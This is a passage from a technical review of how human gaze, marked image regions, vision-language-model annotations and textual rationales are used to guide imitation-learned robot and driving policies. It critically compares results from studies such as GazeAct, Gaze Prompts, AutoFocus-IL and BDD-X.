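Uniform and central targets did worse than no gaze loss, so it matters where the target points. Predicted gaze gained 7.7 points, 55% of the 14.0 gained with recorded gaze, without anyone recording an operator's gaze. Recorded gaze did better than predicted gaze on all six tasks, by four to ten points. Neither study tested maps made by vision-language models, which are another substitute for recorded gaze.

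In simulation, further training on recorded gaze did not improve the predictor's maps. Two differences from GazeAct may explain this. Pani and Yang recorded the gaze of people watching videos of the tasks, not operating the robot, and a success rate of 95.5% left little room for improvement. Watchers' gaze can still help. Pani and colleagues also recorded people watching the simulated spatial tasks, and when they used this gaze directly in the loss, success rose from 57.9% to 69.6%. Their baseline was 28 points below Pani and Yang's on the same benchmark, possibly because they used a single camera view. Pani and Yang's baseline fell to 56.3% when they blanked out one camera.

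The weight of the loss matters as much as the target. The simulation column in the next table covers all four LIBERO task groups.

| Weight λ | Simulation, synthetic gaze | Real robot, GazeAct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.0 | 59.5 |
| 0.001 | 90.8 | 73.5 |
| 0.01 | 82.2 | 58.0 |
| 10 | 41.6 | 38.0 |

Making the loss ten times stronger removed the whole benefit in both studies. The best weight tested, 0.001, adds little to the total loss. If an image has 256 patches, the gaze map lies entirely on one of them, and attention is spread evenly, the KL divergence is ln 256, or about 5.5. This adds 0.0055 to the total loss at a weight of 0.001 and 55 at a weight of 10. Because 0.001 was the smallest weight tested, the best value may be even smaller.

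GazeAct compared weights on the six tasks in the table, and choosing the weight on the same tasks that measure the benefit would exaggerate the benefit. The average gain was 14.0 points on those six tasks and 8.8 on the other twelve, so the benefit is not limited to the first six. The weight of 0.001 had also performed best in the earlier simulations.

### The same gain in familiar and changed scenes

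Half of GazeAct's 100 runs per task used the scene as it was during recording. In the other half, Pani and colleagues moved the objects, changed the appearance of things nearby or added distractors.

| Scene | Without gaze loss | With gaze loss | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 55.8% | 66.8% | 11.0 |
| Changed | 40.3% | 50.3% | 10.0 |

A policy that relies on a misleading cue should do badly when the cue changes. If the gaze loss helped mainly by reducing reliance on such cues, its advantage should be larger in the changed scenes, but it was about the same. The policy with the gaze loss scored 16.4 points lower in the changed scenes than in the familiar one, and the policy without it scored 15.4 points lower. These are falls of 25% and 28%, so the gaze loss did only slightly better even in relative terms. GABRIL made a clearer difference to this fall in the confounded Atari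 games.

The simplest explanation is that the gaze loss made the robot better at finding and handling objects in general. It may also have reduced causal confusion, but the changed scenes were not designed to measure that. Moving a cup mostly tests whether the policy can reach an unfamiliar position, while a new object or background is more likely to disturb a misleading cue, and the published scores combine all these changes. A misleading cue can also cause failures in a familiar scene, as the brake light does once the policy drives. Separate scores for each type of change would show whether gaze helps more against distractors, as it seemed to in Ishida and colleagues' experiment.

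### Gaze Prompts: a crosshair on the image

*Gaze Prompts* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) draws the operator's gaze on the image instead of adjusting attention inside the network. It was published with GazeMani, a dataset of 200 demonstrations for each of six two-armed tasks, about 6.4 hours in total. The operators wore a headset that records gaze as a direction in space. Software finds where that direction meets the virtual sphere on which the headset displays the video, then converts that point to a pixel in the image from the robot's head camera. The wrist cameras' images have no gaze data.

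π0 trains on images with a small cyan crosshair at the recorded gaze point. When the robot works by itself, a second network predicts the point from the last three head-camera images and the instruction, and the software draws the crosshair there. The predicted point is off by about 10 pixels on average in a 224-by-224 image, slightly less than the length of the crosshair's arms.

Zhou and colleagues compared this with plain π0 and with the gaze loss from Pani and Yang's study, using the recorded gaze. Each score is the success rate over 50 runs of one trained policy.

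| Task | Plain π0 | Gaze loss | Crosshair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls of the named colour | 38% | 60% | 72% |
| Stack two cubes in order | 30% | 44% | 52% |
| Clear a table | 16% | 8% | 44% |
| Fold a towel | 42% | 20% | 44% |
| Put a toilet roll on a spindle | 18% | 44% | 72% |
| Catch a rolling ball | 14% | 24% | 52% |
| Average | 26.3% | 33.3% | 56.0% |

Except in towel folding, the crosshair's gain is too large to be due to chance in the test runs. The crosshair also raised the success rate from 20.8% to 49.2% when Zhou and colleagues trained one policy on all six tasks. But they trained each policy only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between training runs.

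A crosshair is itself a cue that accompanies the right action in the recordings, so the policy can learn to follow it without learning why the operator looked there. The policy will then make mistakes whenever the predictor does. *EyeRobot 2.0* (2026) shows this kind of dependence in a related system that uses no human gaze, where a robot learns where to point its own camera. Among distractors, the robot reached for the correct object when it was looking at that object, but mostly missed when it looked in the wrong place.

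Zhou and colleagues tested how much the bowl-stacking policy relied on the crosshair by removing it from the policy's images after training. Success fell from 72% to 58%, still well above plain π0's 38%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training with the crosshair, perhaps because the policy learned from it which bowls mattered. The 14-point drop is only seven runs out of 50, so it could be chance. Some of it may also come from the change in the images, since the policy had trained only on images with a crosshair.

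### Why the gaze loss did so much worse

In Zhou and colleagues' test, the gaze loss raised average success by only 7.0 points, compared with 10.5 in GazeAct. The gain was smaller because the loss halved the success rate for clearing a table and more than halved it for folding a towel. On the other four tasks, it raised success by an average of 18 points.

One possible reason is the weight, λ. Zhou and colleagues kept the value from Pani and Yang's study but replaced the synthetic maps with recorded gaze. If attention is spread evenly over 256 patches, the KL divergence is 5.5 for a gaze map confined to one patch and ln 16, or 2.8, for a map spread evenly over 16. A sharper map can therefore double the penalty without any change in λ. In the earlier studies, the benefit disappeared quickly at higher weights, so tuning might have improved the result. As in the retest of CGL, the researchers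 were also comparing the gaze loss with their own method.

Tuning may not be the whole explanation. Clearing the table and folding the towel take 35 and 40 seconds, while the other tasks take 7 to 13. Each of these two tasks has a single fixed instruction, but the operator's gaze moves from item to item or from edge to edge. The policy's attention therefore has to match all of these targets while depending on the same words throughout. However, GazeAct's demonstrations are nearly as long on average, and the loss helped there. GazeAct also had targets for the wrist cameras, which show the gripper and the object up close, while GazeMani has gaze only for the head camera. The easiest way to separate these explanations would be to run the same policy on the two long tasks with several weights for the loss.

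### Ignoring a cue and knowing what comes next

Gaze can help a robot in two ways. It can direct the policy away from a misleading cue, which reduces causal confusion. It can also give the policy useful information about what comes next, because people tend to look at the next object before they reach for it. This can improve performance even if the policy was not relying on a misleading cue.

The ball-catching task separates the two fairly well, since the ball is the only moving target. Zhou and colleagues trained a policy with each of several crosshairs and ran each policy 50 times. One crosshair marked where the ball would be 541 milliseconds later if it kept its current speed and direction.

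| What the crosshair marks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Predicted human gaze | 52% |
| The ball's extrapolated position | 38% |
| The ball's current position | 12% |
| A random point | 10% |
| No crosshair | 14% |

Marking the ball made no clear difference, even though the marker was on the ball in 94.5% of the frames that Zhou and colleagues checked. This suggests that the policy's problem was not that it attended to the wrong thing. Marking where the ball was going did help, so the useful part of the gaze signal in this task is that it shows where the ball will be. Human gaze beat extrapolation by 14 points, but that is again a difference of only seven runs, too few to establish that people's gaze contains more than a simple forecast.

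On average, the operators' gaze settled near the catching point about a second and a half before the ball arrived. The arm moved 949 milliseconds after the gaze settled, and the ball arrived 541 milliseconds later. When Zhou and colleagues extrapolated the ball's path from the moment the gaze settled, the forecast missed by an average of 420 pixels in a 2,160-pixel image. When they extrapolated from the moment the arm moved, it missed by 118 pixels. This suggests that operators anticipate better than a simple forecast, but the comparison favours them because it defines the correct answer as the place they were looking at.

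Much of the benefit may simply come from information about the ball's motion. π0 acts on the current images only, and a single image doesn't show how fast the ball is rolling or in which direction. The gaze predictor receives three successive frames, and the extrapolation also follows the ball over time, so both crosshairs give the policy information about the ball's motion. The two crosshairs that did not help contain no such information. Testing a policy with three frames and no gaze would show how much of the 38-point gain comes from motion alone. However, extra frames can cause the copycat problem, so a single point may be a safer way to supply the information.

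This also helps explain why the gaze loss improved ball catching by only 10 points. The loss changes what the policy attends to but adds no information when the robot is running, so it cannot help a policy that receives only one image predict where the ball is heading.

Operators also look ahead when the targets are stationary. While clearing the table, they typically looked at the next object 1.7 seconds before the gripper closed on it, and at the place to put it down 0.9 seconds before the gripper opened, when the robot was still carrying the object. A crosshair at the destination helps the policy plan the movement, but a strong gaze loss could draw the policy's attention away from the object in the gripper too soon.

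There is less evidence that gaze also makes robots ignore misleading cues. Zhou and colleagues tested bowl stacking with unfamiliar objects on the table and, in a separate test, without the green backdrop present during recording.

| Scene | Plain π0 | Crosshair |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 38% | 72% |
| With distractors | 40% | 68% |
| Without the backdrop | 22% | 66% |

The distractors did not hurt plain π0, so we can't tell from them whether the crosshair protects against distractors. Removing the backdrop lowered plain π0's success rate by 16 points and the crosshair policy's by six. Plain π0 may have come to depend on the backdrop, and the crosshair may have reduced this dependence, but with 50 runs per score, the ten-point difference between the drops could easily be chance.

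A robot can also learn where to look without human gaze. *ActGaze* (2026) alters parts of the image to learn which ones matter for the action. In a Lego assembly task with clutter around the target brick, the robot succeeded in 15 of 20 trials with this method and 13 without it. Under strong lighting, it succeeded in 11 of 20 either way. These differences are too small to establish whether learned gaze can replace an operator's.

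Neither GazeAct nor *Gaze Prompts* includes a confounded test. Such a test could use demonstrations in which the colour of the tablecloth always matches the correct action, then swap the colours when the robot works by itself. The bookshelf robot described earlier failed in this way, choosing its motion from the background, although nobody had planned the confound.

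## Regions marked by people and by vision-language models

In a saliency annotation, a person deliberately marks the parts of an image that matter, usually by clicking on them or drawing boxes. This is slower than looking, but it can be more complete, because gaze shows only where someone looked. In a frame of driving video, an annotator can mark several things, including lane markings that the driver saw only in peripheral vision, and can leave out an advertisement that the driver glanced at.

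Gaze is recorded while a person acts, whereas a mark records what someone believes mattered, often afterwards and sometimes about another person's action. If a driver braked out of habit, an annotator may still find a plausible reason in the picture and mark it.

### ViSaRL: mark ten frames, predict the rest

To avoid marking thousands of frames by hand, *ViSaRL* (Liang, Thomason and Bıyık, 2024) has people mark a few and trains a network to mark the others. The annotator clicks on whatever matters for the task, such as a drawer handle, and the software places a Gaussian bump on each click, so the result looks like a gaze map with several peaks.

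An encoder then learns from the images and their maps together. Training hides three quarters of the patches, and the encoder has to help rebuild both the image and the map from the rest, so it must learn how a scene's appearance relates to what matters in it. The policy uses the encoder's output, and the map predictor still runs while the robot is operating.

Liang and colleagues recorded ten demonstrations of each of four tabletop tasks on a real robot arm and marked ten frames per task, or about 40 of 10,000 frames. Cloning succeeded in 27 of 40 trials with the marks and in 14 of 40 without them. The largest gain was in putting an apple in a bowl, which rose from one success in ten to six. The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but ten trials per task are too few to compare the tasks.

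They also compared ways of using the map in four simulated tasks, where the policy learned by reinforcement learning with a convolutional encoder.

| What the policy receives | Average success |
|---|---|
| Image | 46% |
| Map alone | 5% |
| Image multiplied by the map | 36% |
| Image with the map as an extra channel | 58% |

Multiplying the image by the map, as AGIL does in one of its two channels, did worse than using the plain image. Adding the map as an extra channel worked best, but it leaves any misleading cue visible in the image. With the encoder described above, success was 48% without marks, 57% with marks only while training the encoder, and 65% with marks throughout. About half the benefit therefore remained when the policy no longer received a map.

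The experiments also showed why people had to mark the regions in 2024. A saliency network trained on 10,553 general photographs consistently picked out the robot arm, the most prominent thing in the picture, but missed the drawer handle and the goal. Training it on five marked frames produced maps that looked much like those from training on 30.

ViSaRL's poor result in the comparison by Banayeeanzade and colleagues is not evidence against marking, because they used recorded gaze instead of marks.

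### EXPAND: marking while judging an agent

EXPAND, an earlier method introduced in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020), collects marks from a person while an agent learns. The trainer watches a replay of the agent's play, judges actions as good or bad, and marks the objects that matter for the decision. Software detects and tracks objects, so in the driving game *Enduro* the trainer mostly deselects the irrelevant ones. Each judgement and its marks apply to the frames shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds earlier.

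EXPAND makes five copies of each judged frame and blurs everything outside the marks by a different amount in each. The agent learns from the judgement on the original and on the copies. A further loss penalises it if the blurring changes its estimates:

$$\mathcal{L}_I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\left\|Q(s,a)-Q(f_i(s),a)\right\|_2$$

Q(s, a) is the reward the agent expects after taking action a in situation s, f_i(s) is the i-th blurred copy, n is the number of copies, and 𝒜 is the set of possible actions. This loss is stricter than the triplet loss of Biswas and colleagues because it penalises any dependence on detail outside the marks, so the agent also learns to ignore anything the trainer forgets to mark.

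Most of the tests used a simulated trainer, with a trained agent supplying the judgements and hand-written rules marking the objects. In *Pong* and a simple taxi game, EXPAND learned a near-optimal policy from 35% fewer samples than methods that used judgements alone. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it did no better than the same learner without marks. Blurring whole frames regardless of the marks did not help, so the benefit depended on which parts stayed sharp.

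Guan and colleagues also tried penalising the difference between the agent's attention and the marks, which is close to what GABRIL does with gaze. That version failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five games. They suggest that matching the marks conflicted with seeking reward. A cloned policy learns from fixed targets, so the failure may not carry over to imitation learning.

Three graduate students then trained agents in *Enduro* for up to 30 minutes each time. They gave an average of 2,026 judgements with marks, only 16% fewer than the 2,405 they gave without, although the object tracker did much of the marking. The agents trained with marks learned faster. The study measured how fast agents learned, with no misleading cue on the screen. But its marks have one advantage over a demonstrator's gaze, because they cover situations that the agent got into by itself, which demonstrations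 may never contain.

### AutoFocus-IL: a model does the marking

By November 2025, a vision-language model, a large network that answers questions about images, could do the marking. Gong and colleagues used one called Qwen2.5-VL-72B in AutoFocus-IL, which turns an ordinary set of demonstrations into maps as follows:

1. The model receives 25 evenly spaced frames from a demonstration. It describes the task, the surroundings and possible risks, and lists objects that could appear.
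2. A separate detector, Grounding DINO, looks for those objects in every frame, and software links the detections into tracks.
3. The software cuts the recording into stretches in which the same objects stay in view. For the first frame of each stretch, the model receives the image, the demonstrator's action, the description and the list of objects, and selects the objects that explain the action. Its choice holds for the whole stretch.
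4. Gaussian bumps at the centres of the selected objects, in the current frame and the four before it, form the map.

If the model reports that an important object is missing from the list, the detector runs again with that object added.

The training loss penalises activity away from the selected objects:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BC} + \lambda\left\|(1-g_t)\odot\psi^2(o_t)\right\|_2$$

ψ(o_t) is the output of the policy's last convolutional layer, enlarged to the size of the image, g_t is the map, scaled from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies them position by position. An activity of 2 counts as 4 where the map is 0, as 0.4 where it is 0.9, and as nothing at the map's peak.

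Whereas CGL and GABRIL push the network's activity towards the map, this loss only discourages activity elsewhere, and the cloning loss determines which of the selected objects the network uses. Training can also lower the penalty without changing the network's behaviour. For example, dividing the layer's output by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten makes the penalty a hundred times smaller. Other parts of the training may limit this, and the results below suggest that the loss does change behaviour.

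Gong and colleagues reran the gaze methods on Banayeeanzade and colleagues' CARLA drives and compared them with AutoFocus-IL. They also added a confounded test, in which icons along the top of the image show the previous action, with a red circle for the brake and arrows for steering and throttle. Each score below averages 20 drives.

| Method | Seen routes | Unseen routes | Seen, with icons | Unseen, with icons |
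|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 47.83 | 12.20 | 32.77 | 8.83 |
| GMD | 39.46 | 11.87 | 32.51 | 9.19 |
| Gaze map as an extra channel | 44.52 | 9.96 | 35.57 | 15.26 |
| GABRIL with GMD | 42.34 | 22.43 | 38.08 | 12.60 |
| GRIL | 50.08 | 21.93 | 44.31 | 16.62 |
| GABRIL | 55.23 | 19.94 | 40.66 | 19.72 |
| AGIL | 53.89 | 28.71 | 33.90 | 21.87 |
| AutoFocus-IL | 62.36 | 30.17 | 44.73 | 26.76 |

AutoFocus-IL clearly outperforms behavior cloning. The paper reports a 104% improvement, but that figure is the mean of four percentage gains, and the two low baselines on unseen routes inflate it. The average score rose 61%, from 25.4 with behavior cloning to 41.0 with AutoFocus-IL.

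The robot tests had ten trials per score, after training on 100 demonstrations of each version of each task.

| Task | Cloning | AutoFocus-IL |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a carrot | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Lift a carrot, with clutter | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Pull a pot | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Pull a pot, with clutter | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The total is 28 successes against 8, a gap far too large to be due to chance. With clutter, cloning had six fewer successes and AutoFocus-IL had two fewer. Gong and colleagues call the cluttered versions confounded, but they describe no link between the extra objects and the demonstrator's actions, so this tests distraction more than causal confusion. For the marking, they also had to train another detector to find the robot's gripper, because Grounding DINO could not.

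### Does it beat human gaze?

Gong and colleagues report that AutoFocus-IL outperforms methods that use human gaze, beating the best of them by more than 2.2 points on seen routes and more than 1.7 on unseen ones. Both leads are smaller than AutoFocus-IL's standard errors, 3.89 and 2.83. The leads given in the text also differ from those in the paper's chart, which are 7.1 points over GABRIL on seen routes and 1.5 over AGIL on unseen ones. With the icons, the leads are 0.4 over GRIL and 4.9 over AGIL.

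If the gaze methods' scores are about as uncertain, the standard error of each difference is between 4 and 6 points, and none of the four leads is convincing by itself. The average over the four columns is stronger evidence, with AutoFocus-IL at 41.0 and AGIL, the best gaze method on average, at 34.6. That gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so luck in the test drives probably doesn't explain it. But these standard errors measure variation between drives, not between training runs.

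A bigger problem is that AutoFocus-IL changes both the source of the maps and the loss, so its lead in the comparison could come from either. Training with AutoFocus-IL's loss on the recorded gaze would separate the two effects, and the data for that already exists.

The paper's own test suggests that how the maps are built matters a great deal. When Gong and colleagues built each map from the current frame alone, without blending in the four earlier frames, the average score fell from 41.0 to 28.3, only 2.9 points above cloning. The model's choice of objects therefore helped little without the blending. They explain that blending makes up for missed detections. It also widens the map, because the bumps grow from 15 pixels for the current frame to 37 for the oldest. Testing a single-frame map with wider bumps would show whether the earlier frames or the extra width helped.

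The icons lowered AutoFocus-IL's score by 28% on seen routes and 11% on unseen ones, compared with 31% and 28% for cloning, 26% and 1% for GABRIL, and 12% and 24% for GRIL. GRIL therefore had the smallest fall on seen routes and GABRIL on unseen ones. These percentages are rough because some scores have errors of around four points, but they give no sign that a model's marks protect against a misleading cue better than gaze does. Most of AutoFocus-IL's advantage with the icons comes from driving better without them.

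GABRIL's four authors also wrote AutoFocus-IL, with two others. They had GABRIL's code and knew how to tune it, so a careless rerun is less likely, but someone else still needs to test the result. GazeAct found that recorded gaze beat predicted gaze, but that doesn't settle the question either, because its predictor was not a vision-language model choosing objects to explain an action.

### Where common sense runs out

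A vision-language model can add knowledge that the recordings don't contain. It has learned from text and pictures that people brake for pedestrians and that a dashboard light comes on because the driver is braking. *Guiding Attention in End to End Driving Models* used a fixed list of object types, which wouldn't distinguish a nearby pedestrian on the road from one on the pavement. AutoFocus-IL can keep the pedestrian on the road and drop the other, as the invented braking example requires.

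But it makes this choice only once per stretch. Suppose a pedestrian stands on the pavement in the first frame and steps off the kerb two seconds later. The same objects are in view, so the stretch continues and the pedestrian remains unselected while the driver brakes. During those frames, the loss penalises the policy for responding to the pedestrian. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that changes within a stretch can make their method miss critical cues. Querying the model again whenever the action changes would fix some of these cases but would take more computation.

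The model's omissions are harder to fix when the demonstrator has an unusual reason for acting. If someone teaches a robot to carry a mug around the far side of a table because their laptop is on the near side, the model may select only the mug, the gripper and the destination, which would explain most people's movements. The loss then penalizes any response to the laptop. The same problem arises when a driver slows at one junction because a child once ran out there, but in that case the reason isn't in the image at all. If the demonstrator made a mistake, the model may still supply a sensible reason for it.

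A better model would make fewer mistakes about ordinary reasons. But if two people could do the same thing in the same scene for different reasons, neither a model nor a hired annotator can tell from the image and the action which reason applies. Only the demonstrator can settle it, by marking the laptop or by saying why they went around. AutoFocus-IL's tests involve driving, a carrot and a pot, where an outsider can easily guess the reasons, so they don't measure how often this ambiguity occurs.

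### The right map with the wrong behaviour

All these methods assume that a network that attends to the right places will behave correctly. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues tested that assumption on image classifiers in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019, revised and published in 2021).

The first experiments trained networks to tell artificial images with one cross from those with two. In the training images, a small box always sat in one bottom corner when there was one cross and in the other when there were two. In the test images, these positions were swapped. An ordinary network learned to rely on the box and misclassified every test image. Most methods that used masks around the crosses avoided this, and the networks that attended more to the crosses also classified better.

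That relationship did not hold on chest X-rays. In one experiment, the network had to detect pneumonia, and medical annotators had drawn boxes around the signs. The X-rays were taken either front-to-back or back-to-front, and 90% of the sick patients' training images came from one of these views. In testing, the link between view and illness was reversed. The next table gives the AUC for ranking sick patients above healthy ones, where 0.5 is again guessing. Overlap compares the annotators' boxes with the pixels the output was most sensitive to. The last column is for networks trained and tested without the misleading link.

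| Training | AUC, link reversed | Overlap with boxes | AUC, no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Shuffle all pixels outside the boxes | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Penalise changes in the representation when those pixels are shuffled | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Train a second network to detect the shuffling, and the first to hide it | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Penalise sensitivity outside the boxes (GradMask) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
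| Penalise sensitivity outside the boxes (RRR) | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

Ordinary training produced more overlap than the method with the best AUC, and the method with the most overlap did no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues came to doubt that saliency maps can show whether a network has learned a shortcut.

The boxes still raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, so this objection applies more to judging a policy by its map than to marking regions. The last column shows that marks can also do harm. When there was no misleading link, the method that had helped most lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60, perhaps because the boxes left out context that the network needed.

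Viviano and colleagues suggest two reasons why a network with a good map can still behave badly. A misleading cue can lie inside the marked region, where no mask can remove it, and filters that the network learns inside the region can also respond to similar patterns outside it. For example, the paddle's movement in *Breakout* is a misleading cue inside a region that any sensible annotator would mark.

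The map may also misrepresent the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that overlap scores conflate whether a map matches human marks with whether it reflects what the model does, so a map can match the marks perfectly while the model relies on something outside them. This is a particular risk when training rewards the match.

Later work is more favourable to training with regions, but it does not establish saliency maps as a test of what a model relies on. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) trained classifiers to match their saliency to task regions learned by a second network. When trained on one collection of photographs and tested on another, its method reached 96.63% accuracy, compared with 91.92% for the best competing method. Aligning saliency can therefore accompany better generalisation, but these regions did not come from people. *Where Not to Learn*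 (2026) trained with object masks and found that saliency overlapped more with the objects, even under saliency methods not used in training. However, it acknowledges that this agreement alone does not prove what a model relies on.

*Where Not to Learn* also trained two comparison models with the ordinary classification loss, using the same masks only to alter the training images. The imitation studies could add a similar control. For AutoFocus-IL, this would mean blurring or replacing whatever the vision-language model left out, then training the policy with ordinary behavioral cloning. If that policy were as robust to the icons as AutoFocus-IL's, the benefit would come from knowing which regions matter, and the penalty on the network's activity would be unnecessary.

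## Stated reasons for actions: driving explanations and the "Tell me why" experiments

Suppose someone teaches a robot to tidy up toys. In every recording, the cubes are red, the balls are blue, and the person puts the cubes in a box. The person looks at each cube before reaching for it, and an annotator would outline the same cube. But colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so neither the gaze nor the outline shows whether the person was collecting red things or cubes. A policy that attends perfectly to the right object in these recordings can still make the wrong choice when there is a red ball.

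A rationale, or stated reason, can name the property the demonstrator is acting on. "I'm putting the cubes away" resolves the ambiguity if the learner connects "cube" to a shape and the sentence changes what the policy does, but either condition can fail.

### Explanations that name one property

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) built this ambiguity into a simple game. An agent moves around a small room with four objects and earns a reward for touching the odd one out. In training, three objects match in colour, shape and texture, and the fourth differs in all three, so the agent can earn every reward by using any one of these properties. In the test, one object has an unusual colour, another an unusual shape and a third an unusual texture, while the fourth has no unusual property. The agent's choice shows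 which property it relies on.

During training, a program produced explanations that described any object the agent stood next to and, after the agent made a choice, gave the reason it was right or wrong, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The explanations used to train each agent mentioned only one property. The agent had to predict these sentences with the same network that chose its moves, and did not receive them as input. It had no explanations during the test.

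| Explanations in training | Chose the unusual colour | Chose the unusual shape | Chose the unusual texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 24.2% | 15.4% |
| Colour only | 95.5% | – | – |
| Shape only | – | 87.5% | – |
| Texture only | – | – | 86.2% |

Without explanations, the agents preferred colour, the easiest of the three properties to learn. Explanations about texture raised the share of choices based on texture from 15% to 86%, although the reward never favoured texture over colour. Each percentage is an average over only three training runs, but the differences are much larger than the spread between runs.

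In a related task, where the odd one out differed in a single property, agents with explanations succeeded 91.3% of the time and agents without them 61.9%. Random explanations unrelated to the objects in the room did not help, so the content of the explanations mattered, not just having something extra to predict. Supplying the explanations as input did not help either. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that an agent can ignore an input more easily than something it has to predict.

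These agents learned by reinforcement, not imitation. The result may still carry over to behavioural cloning, because recorded actions could fit three rules equally well, just as the rewards did here, but the experiments did not test this. The explanations were also always correct and referred to the same property throughout training, whereas most people would be less consistent.

The learner must also know what the words in an explanation mean, or be able to learn it. The agents started with no knowledge of language, but they could learn what "striped" meant because colours, shapes and textures recombined from one game to the next, even though the odd one out always differed in all three. In the brick recordings, these features never recombine, so a learner that encountered the word "cube" only there could attach it to redness as easily as to shape, and the sentence would be as ambiguous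 as the picture. The meaning has to come from elsewhere, such as a network already trained on text and images. Masked IRL, which turns an instruction into a list of relevant features, also needs the words to have a meaning before it processes the demonstrations.

### BDD-X: an observer explains the driver

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced BDD-X (Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation), the best-known collection of driving rationales. It covers 6,984 dashboard videos, totaling more than 77 hours, with over 26,000 annotated actions. Paid annotators who knew US driving rules watched the videos, which they could pause and rewind. They imagined themselves as driving instructors, as the viewers in BDD-A's gaze recordings did. For each action, they marked the start and end and described in separate boxes what the driver did ("The car is moving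 into the left lane") and why ("because the school bus in front of it is stopping").

To see whether annotators agree, Kim and colleagues had two people annotate each of 998 videos. In 165 clips, both described the action in identical words, so their reasons could be compared using CIDEr, which scores shared phrases and gives more weight to distinctive ones. The two reasons for the same clip scored 201 on average, compared with 137 for reasons from different videos with the same action. Annotators therefore respond to the particular scene rather than just writing the usual reason for stopping or turning.

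However, observers can agree with each other and still be wrong about the driver's reasons. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the annotations are rationalisations written afterwards, but argue that the visible scene can reveal typical causes. In their example, a right-turn sign explains why a driver turned right. But the driver may have been heading home and would have turned right without the sign.

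The system trained on this data has a controller, which predicts acceleration and changes of course, and a second network, which writes the explanation. In one version, the explanation network uses the controller's attention directly. In another, it has its own attention, which a KL penalty pulls towards the controller's. This penalty resembles the gaze losses described earlier, but its target is the controller's attention instead of a person's gaze.

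This makes the explanation more likely to mention what the controller attended to. It cannot improve the controller, which Kim and colleagues trained and froze before training the explanation network. If the controller had learned to brake because of a dashboard light, the human reasons would not have changed that. The effect on the explanations was also small. Judges accepted 66.0% of them with the penalty, 64.0% with no link between the two networks, and 62.4% with directly shared attention. The difference between the first two is five clips out of 250. For all three versions, judges accepted more than 90% of the descriptions of the action.

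### Advice that changes the controller

The next two studies from Jinkyu Kim's group did use language to train the controller. In *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles*, Kim, Misu and colleagues (2019) collected advice for 5,675 clips of about 20 seconds. Annotators described what the driver was doing and, separately, what the driver should pay attention to. The researchers turned the first kind of description into instructions, such as "Go straight and stop at an intersection", and the second into statements, such as "There is a pedestrian pushing a stroller through the crosswalk".

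The controller multiplies its visual features by a numerical summary of the advice. The next table gives the median errors on held-out recordings. The attention penalty in the last row trains the controller to attend to the same places without advice as with it.

| Advice in training | Advice in the test | Speed error (km/h) | Steering error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.98 | 3.92 |
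| What to do | What to do | 4.25 | 3.53 |
| What to watch | What to watch | 3.28 | 3.78 |
| What to watch | None | 3.55 | 4.01 |
| What to watch, with attention penalty | None | 3.36 | 3.96 |

Telling the controller what to do reduced its steering error but increased its speed error. The steering improvement is weak evidence of learning, because the instruction describes the action the controller has to predict. The last row is more informative because the controller received no advice during the test. Its speed error was still 16% below that of the controller trained without advice, so it had learned something lasting from sentences about what to watch, although its steering was no better.

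Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, removed the need for a person to supply advice on the road. Their model learns from BDD-X to write an observation ("the light is red"), translate it into a command ("the car is stopped") and predict the car's path over the next three seconds from the images and the command. When the controllers were also given the car's current speed, adding this language module to one with four fixed navigation commands lowered the median error from 1.35 to 0.81 metres. Without the speed input, the error fell only from 2.28 to 2.14 metres, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on an input that also reveals what the driver was already doing.

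They then tested the model in the CARLA simulator, where it failed to stop for a red light in heavy rain and for a stop marking. It failed less often when they told it "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign". The words therefore influence this controller, but in these tests a person supplied the missing observation. The main measurements in both studies compare predictions with recordings, and a policy that relies on the brake light also does well on that test.

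### Chain-of-causation labels

Recent driving models write out their reasoning before they produce a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes a VLA from NVIDIA, identifies three common faults in earlier datasets of driving rationales. Many rationales are vague ("be cautious"), some cite background conditions such as sunny weather, and some cite events that had not yet happened, because the annotator had watched the whole clip.

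NVIDIA's labels, called chains of causation, aim to prevent these faults by separating the possible causes from the outcome:

1. Software or an annotator finds the moment of decision, typically half a second before the car starts to brake, turn or otherwise change what it is doing.
2. The annotator sees the two seconds before that moment and lists whatever could matter for the decision, such as a pedestrian or the state of a traffic light.
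3. The annotator then sees the next six seconds and picks the decision from a fixed list of seven choices for speed and eight for steering.
4. The annotator writes a sentence linking the decision to causes from the first list, along with the route or traffic rules where they apply.

The annotator should prefer the immediate cause. If a car stops behind another car, with a red light further ahead, the annotator should record the other car as the cause, not the light. If nothing on the list explains the decision, the annotator can mark the cause as unobserved, which reduces the pressure to invent one. This is clearly better than asking for the reason after the whole video.

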